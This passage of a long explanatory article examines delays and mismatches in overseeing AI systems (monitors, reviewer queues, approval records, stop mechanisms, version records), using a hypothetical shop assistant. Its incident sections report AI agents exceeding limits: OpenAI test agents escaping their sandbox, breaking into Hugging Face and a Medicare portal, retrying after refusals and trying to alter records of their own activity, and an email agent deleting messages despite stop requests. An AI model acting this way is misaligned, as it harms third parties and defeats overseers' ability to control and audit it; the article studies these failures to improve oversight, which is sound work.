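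Old test results can mislead after an update even when the overall score does not fall. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly before an update and 910 after it, it may have corrected 70 earlier mistakes and made 60 new ones. For the shop, those 60 could include every question about refunds on damaged goods. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore proposes counting corrected mistakes and new ones separately.

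The developer may not expect a harmless update to affect safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even if the new data contains nothing harmful. A safety test of the original model therefore does not cover the shop's fine-tuned copy.

### Updates that nobody announces

A company that uses a model through a provider may not know when the provider updates it. An opinion piece in Gulf News argues that a passed test can then be more dangerous than a failed one, because it reassures managers about a version that no longer exists. The piece cites a survey of more than 800 people in risk and IT, in which only 34% said their organisation kept a formal inventory of its AI models. The author's organisation commissioned the survey, and the piece gives no figure for how often providers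 make unannounced changes.

The shop can look for these changes by sending the same test prompts every day and comparing the results. The size of the test set determines which changes it can detect. If the assistant's monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, a set of 200 normally produces two flags. A rise to 15% would produce 30, which would be easy to notice. A rise to 2% would produce only four, and the two extra flags could easily come from random variation in the model's replies. With 5,000 prompts, the same doubling would add 50 flags, but the shop would have to pay for 5,000 replies a day.

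The set needs harmful prompts as well. The Mistral update that halved detection also reduced the number of flags on harmless prompts, so it would have looked like an improvement on a set with only harmless prompts. A provider that lets customers choose a dated version removes most of this uncertainty until it retires that version.

### When the rule changes

A rule can also change while the model stays the same. Updating the shop's monitor for the 14-day refund limit was easy because an engineer only had to edit a number, but many rules take judgement to apply. Suppose that from Monday at 09:00 the shop no longer takes back opened headphones unless they are faulty, and a classifier checks whether each reply follows the rules. The times below are invented.

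| Part | How the new rule reaches it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's instructions | An engineer edits the prompt | Monday 10:00 |
| Classifier that reads the policy | An engineer edits the policy text and tests it on old cases | Monday 12:00 |
| Reviewers | They read a memo at the change of shift | Monday 15:00 |
| Trained classifier | Staff label new examples, and the team retrains and tests it | Three weeks later |
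| Model's own training | The provider trains a new version | Months later, if at all |

At 11:00 the assistant correctly refuses to take back an opened pair. The trained classifier flags the refusal as unfair, because customers could return opened pairs in all its training examples. A reviewer who has not seen the memo agrees with the classifier and pays the refund, overruling the assistant, the only part of the system with the current rule.

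The reviewer's decision may also become a training example. If the team retrains the classifier on 9,500 decisions about headphones from before the change and 500 from after it, the classifier will mostly learn the old rule. The team therefore needs to record, with each label, which version of the rule applied and which version the reviewer had read. It can then drop or relabel the old decisions that the new rule affects and keep the rest.

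OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, avoids this retraining by reading the written policy with every request. The shop could change the policy text and apply the new rule to the next reply. But with a policy of 2,000 tokens and a reply of 160, the classifier reads more than 13 times as much text as one that reads only the reply, though saving the processed policy for reuse would avoid most of the repeated work. Reasoning about the policy also takes time, which matters if the customer is waiting.

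A written policy must also be clear enough to apply. "Opened" may or may not include a box with a broken seal, and reviewers may have settled that question over hundreds of decisions without adding the answer to the policy. A classifier trained on those decisions can learn the answer, but one that reads the policy may guess or follow a common rule from its own training, just as models sometimes disregard a retrieved document. Changing one sentence of the policy can also affect its verdicts on unrelated cases, so the shop should rerun old cases before using the new text.

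A team can combine the two kinds by using the policy-reading classifier to check replies from the first day and label stored ones, then training a faster classifier on those labels. This may take little data. In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, ordinary probes trained on 600 prompts labelled by the classifier Llama Guard 3 predicted its labels with an AUC of 0.97 on one set of prompts and 0.89 on another. The probes would also have learned Llama Guard 3's mistakes, so people still need to check a sample.

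Some rules change because the classifier missed something. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records and deployed on 30 March 2026. While the guardrail ran from April to June, a second system looked for threats that got past it. The researchers picked six of these threats and trained six successive versions of the guardrail to deal with them. Three were new disguises, such as rewriting a harmful request in classical Chinese, and three were subjects the guardrail had not covered, such as help with gambling. Adding one sentence to a written policy could cover gambling. A policy change would probably help less with classical Chinese, because the rule already covers the harmful request but the classifier fails to recognise it.

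### Late labels and over-correction

To correct a monitor, a team has to learn which of the monitor's decisions were wrong, and that can take weeks. Suppose the shop scores each refund request from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud and blocks those above a threshold. Two weeks later, staff open the returned parcel and label the request honest or fraudulent. Today's labels therefore apply to requests judged under the threshold of two weeks ago. If the team has changed the threshold since then and relies on these labels to adjust it again, it may correct the same error twice.

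In an idealised version, e(t) is the difference between the threshold and its best value at time t, d is the delay, and k is the strength of the correction. The threshold changes at the rate

de/dt = −k × e(t − d)

With k = 0.5 a week, the team responds to an old error of 10 points by lowering the threshold 5 points a week. The error settles to zero only if k × d, where d is the delay in weeks, is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a two-week delay, the error settles when k = 0.5, because k × d is 1, but not when k = 1, because k × d is 2. The table starts with a threshold that has been 10 points too high for at least two weeks.

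| Week | Error with k = 0.5 | Error with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | −5 | −10 |
| 6 | −1.7 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.6 | −26 |

With k = 0.5, the threshold is right after two weeks, but the team still sees labels from when it was too high and keeps lowering it. The threshold becomes too low before the error dies away. With k = 1, each swing is larger than the last, so the shop alternates between letting fraud through and blocking honest customers, even though every correction looks reasonable based on the latest labels.

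The limit of π/2 is the case where the swings neither grow nor shrink. If the error follows cos(ωt), its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), and the correction is −k cos(ωt − ωd). The two match at all times when ωd = π/2 and k = ω, so k × d = π/2. A full cycle then lasts four times the delay, which is eight weeks for the shop, and a regular eight-week pattern in its false alarms would be a sign of over-correction. To avoid overshooting at all, k × d must stay at or below about 0.37, which limits the shop's k to 0.18 a week.

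These limits are approximate because real teams adjust thresholds in steps and their labels are noisy. The delay also includes the time to retrain, test and release. If that takes another week, then with k = 0.5, k × d rises from 1 to 1.5, just below the limit.

The shop can avoid most of the problem by storing the fraud score of every request. When the labels arrive two weeks later, it works out which threshold would have been best for those requests and compares that with today's threshold instead of the one in use at the time. That way, it doesn't keep correcting an error it has already fixed. It will still be late to notice a new kind of fraud, because the labels are two weeks old.

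Stored scores don't help with requests the monitor blocked. If the shop refuses a refund and no parcel arrives, nobody learns whether the customer was honest. A threshold that is too low therefore blocks honest customers without leaving evidence that they were honest. The shop could have a person examine a small random sample of blocked requests, though this would take some staff time and make those customers wait.

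## Delays in human approval and review

A person can approve an agent's action beforehand or review it afterwards. The trade-off is the same as with blocking and asynchronous monitors, but the delays are much longer. If the reviewer is half an hour behind, requiring approval delays every refund by that long, while reviewing afterwards means that if the shop's assistant misreads the refund policy, it can pay wrong refunds for half an hour before anyone notices.

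### How long a case waits

Suppose one reviewer clears an average of 20 cases an hour, or one every three minutes. If cases arrived exactly three minutes apart and each took exactly three minutes, none would wait in line. Real cases arrive in bunches, though, and the reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to clear cases that haven't arrived yet. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take a random time to clear. The mean time from arrival to decision is then

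1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The last column of the table shows how many steps an agent takes in that time if it keeps working and acts every five seconds.

| Cases arriving per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision | One case in 20 takes longer than | Agent's steps in the mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
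| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | 72 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 180 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 720 |
| 25 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from 16 to 19 cases an hour, the workload grows by less than a fifth but the time to a decision quadruples. At 25 arrivals an hour, the reviewer can clear only 20, so the backlog grows by five every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 40 cases are waiting, and a case that arrives then will take about two hours even if the reviewer stays late.

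With a second reviewer taking cases from the same queue, the mean time to a decision would be about five minutes at 25 arrivals an hour. At 19 arrivals an hour, it would fall from an hour to about four minutes, but each reviewer would be idle slightly more than half the time. A manager who sees this idle time as waste may remove one reviewer and bring back the one-hour delay.

The model overestimates waits when cases take similar amounts of time to review. If every case took exactly three minutes, the time in line would halve, and the mean time to a decision would be 9 minutes with 16 arrivals an hour and about 32 with 19. The model also assumes that someone is always on duty, so it underestimates waits outside working hours. If the shop's reviewers leave at 17:30 on Friday and return at 09:00 on Monday, a request that arrives just after they leave waits at least 63 and a half hours.

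### When an approval expires

Suppose a reviewer approves the assistant's request to refund £140 to the card that paid for a coffee machine. Before the assistant pays, the facts can change, for example if the bank returns the money after a complaint. The plan can change if the card has been cancelled and the assistant decides to pay into a bank account the reviewer never saw. Permissions can also change if the shop withdraws the reviewer's authority over refunds of that size or gives the assistant a new payment tool. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that an agent's powers can grow gradually as it gains more tools, without anyone reassessing whether those powers still suit its task.

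The shop can guard against these changes by storing each approval as a record with exact terms:

| Part of the record | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund £140 for order 4410 to the original card | Paying another amount or another account |
| State | Version 17 of the order, version 9 of the refund policy | Paying after either has changed |
| Approver | Reviewer 3, who may approve up to £500 | Paying after the reviewer has lost that authority |
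| Time limit | 12:00 today | Using the approval days later |
| Number of uses | One | Paying twice on one approval |

When the payment is made, the database compares it with this record in the same atomic operation that checks prices and stock. If anything differs, the database rejects the payment and the assistant has to ask again.

The time limit covers changes that nobody thought to list. If the relevant facts change at an average rate r, the chance of a change stays below p when the limit is no longer than

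−ln(1 − p) / r

For a fact that changes every 30 days on average, accepting a 1% risk that it has changed allows a delay of 7.2 hours. For a price that changes once a day, the limit is only about 14 minutes. The delay should be measured from when the system reads the price, not from when the reviewer clicks "approve". If 16 cases arrive each hour, 38% of requests would pass the limit before the reviewer decides, and sending them back for another approval would lengthen the queue. The shop can avoid most of this by loading the current price when the reviewer opens the case. Time in the queue then no longer counts toward the limit, and fewer than 1% of requests would expire before a decision.

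Many people give agents much looser approvals than this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before it runs each command, but users can write rules that skip the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Many of the rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, and so do almost anything on the computer. Such a rule is not limited to an exact action or a particular state, and it never expires. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether most commands may run, and Claude Code ignores the broadest rules so that they cannot bypass the classifier.

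A classifier can also treat an approval as covering more than the user agreed to. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the stored history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

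### When nobody answers

A request with a time limit needs a default outcome in case no one decides in time. The shop should choose the outcome that is easier to undo. For a large refund, that means not paying, because the shop can still pay tomorrow but may never recover money sent by mistake. The software should also withdraw the expired request, so that a reviewer working through Friday's list on Monday can't approve it by accident.

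For some decisions, waiting for human approval causes harm. If a monitor detects signs that someone is emptying a customer's gift-card balance, the shop should freeze the account first and have a person review it afterwards. The reviewer can unfreeze it in seconds if the alarm was false.

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the model gets the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and asks the user. If the program is running without a user, it ends the session instead.

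OpenAI changed its defaults after its agents attacked another company in July 2026. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying behaviour, and now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this takes the full hour allowed, an agent acting every five seconds would take 720 steps before the pause. The most severe alarms page someone at any hour, but for now an agent can keep running if nobody responds. OpenAI is building software that would end the test in that case.

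### Approving out of habit

Quick reviews don't help much if reviewers approve everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, and it had earlier reported 93%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a programming task with the agent, and the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

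People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 20 cases an hour, the shop's reviewer would reach 50 in two and a half hours. Refund cases take more thought than permission prompts, so the decline may be slower, but the shop shouldn't assume that a reviewer is as careful in the afternoon as in the morning.

In the same data, a habitual approver adds little to an automated check. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

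Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default for most individual and team users, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not harm anything of theirs. People probably pay more attention when their own files are at risk, but even three times the testers' rate would be far below the classifier's.

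Users treat plans differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. Plans appear less often than permission requests, and they describe something the user cares about and can judge. Many of those users may simply have wanted the work done another way, so the 39% does not measure how often users detect problems.

The shop can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a made-up refund request that breaks the rules. If reviewers approve most of these, shortening the queue will speed up their decisions but won't help them catch bad requests.

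### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

Reviewers learn to expect harmless cases when nearly all the cases they see are harmless. Snowflake, a company that sells data-storage and analysis software, built a detector for dangerous use of AI agents and had reviewers examine 610 internal sessions that it had flagged. Snowflake reports these results:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
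| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |

The reviewers had to examine 29 sessions for every one they confirmed. At 20 sessions an hour, they would confirm one about every hour and a half. They probably took much longer, because they compared each request with the agent's actions, the evidence that someone had authorised those actions, and the outcome. Much of the harmless work, such as checking permissions or reviewing the company's own defences, resembled an attack.

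Snowflake warns that these figures do not represent the detector's accuracy in normal use. The review covered only sessions that the detector flagged, so it gives no information about dangerous sessions the detector missed. The reviewers also applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved.

A second automated check can reduce the number of false alarms that reach a person, but it also dismisses some real alarms. In auto mode, a quick filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check that reasons about the request then reviews them. Anthropic ran both on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If a person had to examine every false alarm among 10,000 harmless actions, at three minutes each, the second stage would cut the work from 850 cases to 40, or from more than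 42 hours to two. But the share of the 52 excessive actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer would have done with the extra 810 cases. A careful reviewer with enough time would catch some of the actions that the second stage lets through, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have approved most of them.

Computer-security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those in security operations centres experience burnout, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring AI agents according to the harm they could do, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings.

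### Messages that fail to stop an agent

Even a reviewer who notices a problem at once needs a way to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ended the program by hand.

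Delay was not the main cause here. She noticed the deletions as they happened and responded immediately, but the instruction that should have prevented them was gone and her messages had no effect. A model may not read a chat message until it has finished a series of actions, and it may not follow the message even then. Ending the program or revoking its mailbox password works whatever the model does, and revoking the password also stops any copies of the agent running elsewhere.

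The shop should therefore give its staff a stop button that works outside the model. Pressing it should cancel the assistant's access to the payment system and discard payments waiting to go out. Payments already sent should go on a separate list for someone to check. The shop should also make the approval requirement a setting in the payment software, so that it still applies if a summary of the conversation omits it.

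Response time mattered more in another case at Meta. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Faster detection would have given people less time to see or copy the data, though it would not have prevented the exposure.

### How long the Hugging Face attack went unexplained

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents in the tests escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give most of the dates. Times are in UTC.

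| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity; staff trace it to a test and let the test continue | Early warning |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised service offline; it resumes the tests on 7 July | Early warning |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | Early warning, missed |
| 11 July | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face's production systems | Onset |
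| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents' network access | Containment at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible | Public notification |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | Detection at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | Containment at OpenAI begins |
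| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Attribution and notification |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that did most of the damage | Further containment |

It is less clear when Hugging Face detected the attack. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on the 13th, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday the 11th.

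noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later report on about 17,600 actions recovered from the attack. They took place between 9 and 13 July, about two-thirds of them on Saturday and Sunday, and some were part of the escape from OpenAI's test environment. On Saturday alone there were 7,677, or about one every 11 seconds. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

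Slow responses explain only part of what went wrong. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert and correctly linked it to a test, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. A faster reviewer who made the same judgement would have made no difference. Similarly, according to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority enough to reveal what was happening.

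The delay in attribution left OpenAI's own systems exposed. Hugging Face could stop the attack on its side without knowing who was behind it, but OpenAI's tests continued. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI. If OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents on 13 July, it would probably have stopped the tests and removed that material before the later agents could use it.

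More than five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first move to stop the tests. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's new rule requires a pause 30 minutes after an alert if staff can't rule out a real problem. That pause would have come about two hours before 14:43, but staff would have needed to know which test to pause. OpenAI reported that the main group of models was shut down by 23 July, and it found and shut down another version on 29 July.

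OpenAI claims that the monitors it has since deployed, which read the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. That may be true, but the events of 27 June show that an alert doesn't guarantee a decision to stop, so the rule that staff should pause when unsure is probably the more important change. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, but Redwood Research notes that their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation. The dates for OpenAI's response therefore come mainly from OpenAI, without an outside check of the response.

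### Three months before Australia was told

OpenAI found another break-in while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June, one of its agents had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

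Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and the Guardian's reporting, places the discovery in mid-August and gives the later dates. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* also gives 15 September as the date Services Australia, which runs the portal, reported the break-in to the government's cyber-security centre.

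| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From access on 18 June to discovery by OpenAI in mid-August | About 58 days |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email on 10 September | About 26 days |
| From the email to someone reading it on 11 September | 1 day |
| From reading it to the report to the cyber-security centre on 15 September | 4 days |
| From that report to the agency's first request to OpenAI for details on 22 September | 7 days |

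The longest delay came before OpenAI emailed the agency, when neither of them knew about the break-in. Press coverage concentrated on the late email to a general inbox, but staff checked that inbox once a day, so using it added at most a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

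OpenAI chose to wait 26 days after discovering the break-in before notifying the agency. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. This was not unreasonable in itself, since early reports of a break-in are often partly wrong. But the agency couldn't look for damage or close the security gap until it knew, and OpenAI could have sent a short warning on the first day and a fuller account later. OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations even when it has only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later break-in within 48 hours, after adding alarms that go off during a test if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't.

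None of these delays caused the break-in. The agent had been collecting public figures on medical spending, and when the portal refused it access one way, it tried another. Arora argues that a monitor should treat a second attempt after a refusal as a warning sign. Such a monitor could have stopped the agent that same day, before anyone had to investigate or send an email.

### Whether people can keep up

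The volume of activity is the strongest argument that people can't supervise agents step by step. Hugging Face's log of the attack had more than 17,000 events. One reviewer reading 20 an hour would need about 850 hours, or 21 working weeks. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's review of its past incidents covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

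A reviewer who reads every step may still miss the harm. Huang argues that people approve individual operations while the harm comes from the combined outcome, so a record could contain 47 approvals and no sign of that outcome. People who review a monitor's alarms can also make mistakes. The Indian Express describes a METR design in which a monitor pauses a test and sends a suspicious action to a person. METR lists a reviewer wrongly clearing the action among the ways the design could fail.

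The argument for keeping people involved is that they have information automated checks lack. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the detector's confidence could replace knowing who had authorised the work. Most of the misses by Anthropic's classifier came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user would have known. AI monitors can also be deceived. Arora cites a finding that about one in five agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter records of their own activity, and a monitor that relies on records the agent can edit may miss the evidence. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems.

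Most of the evidence against human oversight concerns people who approve many small steps, and much less of it concerns people who judge a whole plan or decide whether to stop an agent. Claude Code users clearly engage more with plans, but Anthropic's experiment hid dangerous commands only in permission requests, so it can't show whether users would notice a dangerous plan. On 27 June, trained staff with time to investigate made the wrong decision about whether to stop. People making fewer, larger decisions will probably do better than people clicking through prompts, but there is still little evidence for this.

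Sending fewer cases to the reviewer would shorten the queue. Suppose the shop required approval only for refunds above £120, instead of £100, and this reduced the cases for review from 19 an hour to 16. The mean time to a decision would fall from an hour to 15 minutes. The assistant would pay three more refunds an hour without approval, averaging about £110 each. If 2% of them were wrong, the shop would lose about £6.60 an hour, which is less than it would pay a second reviewer. The added loss would be smaller if the reviewer would have missed some of the wrong refunds anyway.

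## Coordinating updates and limits across the whole system

Even with a short approval queue, the new refund limit would reach the shop's reviewers, monitor and index at different times. Updating each part faster shortens the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. The shop therefore also needs rules for the whole system, starting with a list of which versions of the parts belong together.

### Recording which versions belong together

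Ordinary software has a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library a program uses. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI systems have no equivalent. No file records which embedding model an index needs or which model's reply format a prompt depends on, and no program enforces the match.

A release record fills this gap by naming the versions that a team has tested together. The shop's record might look like this:

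| Part | Version in release 58 | Must match |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's dated name | Prompt, monitor |
| Prompt | 31 | Model, monitor |
| Embedding model and index | 4 | Each other |
| Monitor and its threshold | 5 | Model, prompt |
| Refund tool | 12 | Prompt, waiting approvals |
| Refund policy | 9 | Index, monitor, reviewers' guidelines |

The deployment software can then reject any combination that is not on record. The search engine Elasticsearch already does this for its own indexes. According to Elastic's *Troubleshoot upgrades*, a restarting server stops with an error if it finds an index from an incompatible older version. An engineer would notice the stopped server within minutes, whereas the mismatched embeddings in Paul and Nandy's incident went unnoticed for nine days.

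The system should also log the release number with every answer and action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds to this record the prompt, the retrieved passages with their similarity scores, and the filter that determined which documents the user could see. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus, a team rebuilds its index with a new embedding model, tightens a monitor and edits the prompt within two weeks. Answers get worse, but response times and error rates look normal. If the log holds the versions, the team can restore one part at a time and rerun the requests that got bad answers to find the cause.

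The record is least reliable for a model that the shop rents. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only one of nine providers even partly named the exact version it had evaluated. A dated model name helps, but customers have no public way to verify that the weights, hidden instructions and safety classifiers behind it are the ones the provider tested. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" meant to identify the configuration behind a reply, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that it is not a stable reference even for dated models. Once the provider retires a model, the shop can restore only its own parts of a release that used it.

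### Setting a freshness target

A freshness target is the maximum age the shop allows for its copy of a source. Many teams never chose their target, and it is only implied by their update schedule. Pan points out that "we re-index nightly" describes a job, and that nobody owns the limit it implies and no alarm goes off when a run fails. He recommends writing down the maximum delay, the documents it covers, how to measure it and who gets the alert.

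The staleness formula turns the cost of an error into a limit. If a source changes at an average rate r, a stale answer costs c on average and the shop accepts an expected loss of at most L per answer, the oldest copy it should use has the age

−ln(1 − L/c) / r

This is the formula for approval time limits, with L/c as the accepted risk. The table uses invented costs and a limit of 1p per answer.

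| Source | Average time between changes | Cost of a stale answer | Greatest allowed age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | 30 days | £5 | 1.4 hours |
| Delivery charges | 90 days | £1 | 22 hours |
| Product descriptions | 180 days | 50p | 3.6 days |
| Stock count | 2 hours | £3 | 24 seconds |

Copies in the shop's nightly index get as old as 26 hours, which meets only the target for product descriptions. An hourly hash comparison with five minutes of processing keeps copies under 65 minutes old, which is recent enough for the refund policy. The assistant should read the stock count directly from the database.

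Checking more often eventually costs more than it saves. Suppose 40 customers a day ask about refunds and each indexing run costs 1p. Stale answers and indexing together cost £3.90 a day with the nightly job and 40p with hourly checks. Checks every five minutes would raise the total to £2.91, nearly all of it for the checks.

Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* advises measuring the whole path from source to user instead of each stage. The shop's index could meet its 65-minute limit and customers could still get text that was seven hours old, because a cache keeps answers for six hours. Google also lists three common kinds of target. One requires a given share of data to arrive within a set time, such as 99% within 30 minutes. Another limits the age of the oldest data. The third, which only requires a job to finish on time, is the weakest because the job can still miss a document.

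A target that allows exceptions can also permit one long failure. Chicoine (2024) describes freshness limits at the software company Coveo that data must meet in 95% of minutes. Over a 30-day month, that permits 36 hours outside the limit, which could all come at once. The shop's index was wrong for 19 hours after the Monday change, so it could have met such a target. A second limit on the length of any single breach would prevent this. Google, Pan and Chicoine all write from experience and don't measure how many errors their targets prevented.

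### Reading everything from the same moment

If a model and a monitor read the policy a few minutes apart and it changes in between, they will have different versions, and no limit on the age of their copies prevents this. Databases prevent such mismatches with a consistent snapshot, in which a program reads every item as it stood at one chosen moment.

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) presents Google's system for deciding who may open a document. ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar* explains a problem the system has to solve. Someone removes a colleague from a document's access list and then adds confidential text. If the system applies the old list to the new text, the colleague can read it.

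The timestamp Zanzibar gives each check affects how long the check takes. According to course notes from Brown University, a very recent timestamp rules out caches, which may not have received the latest change, so the check may need data from far away. With an older timestamp, the check can usually use a nearby copy.

The shop faces the same trade-off. Its newest complete snapshot is only as recent as its most out-of-date part. If the monitor's settings are a minute old and the index is 65 minutes old, the assistant can either wait for the index to update, which delays the customer, or use a snapshot from 65 minutes ago. With that snapshot, the assistant would offer a 30-day refund at 09:05 on Monday and the monitor would approve it, because both would be using the expired rule.

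It takes less work to keep the current policy's version number in the shop's database and store a version number with every passage and cached answer. Before using a passage, the assistant compares its version number with the current one. If the passage belongs to version 9 and the policy is at version 10, the assistant reads the live page instead. The payment still needs an atomic check against the current rule. The model's training cannot be part of a snapshot, so the prompt has to supply the rule.

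### Changing parts in the right order

Before one part of the system starts sending data in a new format, the part that reads it must be able to handle that format. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a method with two phases, prepare and activate. Suppose a monitor looks for the refund amount on the last line of the model's reply, and a new model will put it in a separate field. The monitor must be able to read that field before the new model starts using it.

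| Stage | Monitor can read | Model writes | How to undo the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Last line | Last line | |
| Prepare | Both | Last line | Restore the old monitor |
| Activate | Both | Separate field | Restore the old model and keep the new monitor |

If the model changed first, the monitor would read the amount from the wrong place. In a rollback, the model must return to its old version before the monitor does. After activation, some payments in the new format may be waiting for approval, and the original monitor could not read them. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the phases to find problems with the first change while it can still undo it. It also checks that every server has the update, because one old monitor among ten would misread a tenth of the replies.

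If a probe reads activations, the team has to keep weights and a threshold for it for each model version, and use those that match the version recorded with the request.

Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook during an update. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (2021) warns of a batch job that still writes version 1 of a format when the server already expects version 2. If the shop changes how it labels passages, its indexing job could likewise keep writing the old format.

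AWS bases its advice on experience, but researchers have measured the problem it addresses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, examined 123 upgrade failures in eight systems, including the database Cassandra. About two thirds happened because two versions could not work together. Of all the upgrade failures, 63% were discovered only in production, and 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general in an earlier study. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) found 58 version incompatibilities among 772 configuration errors, and 33 of the 58 followed an upgrade. Neither study covers language models, whose mismatches are probably harder to notice because they seldom cause a crash.

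### Rolling back without restoring old facts

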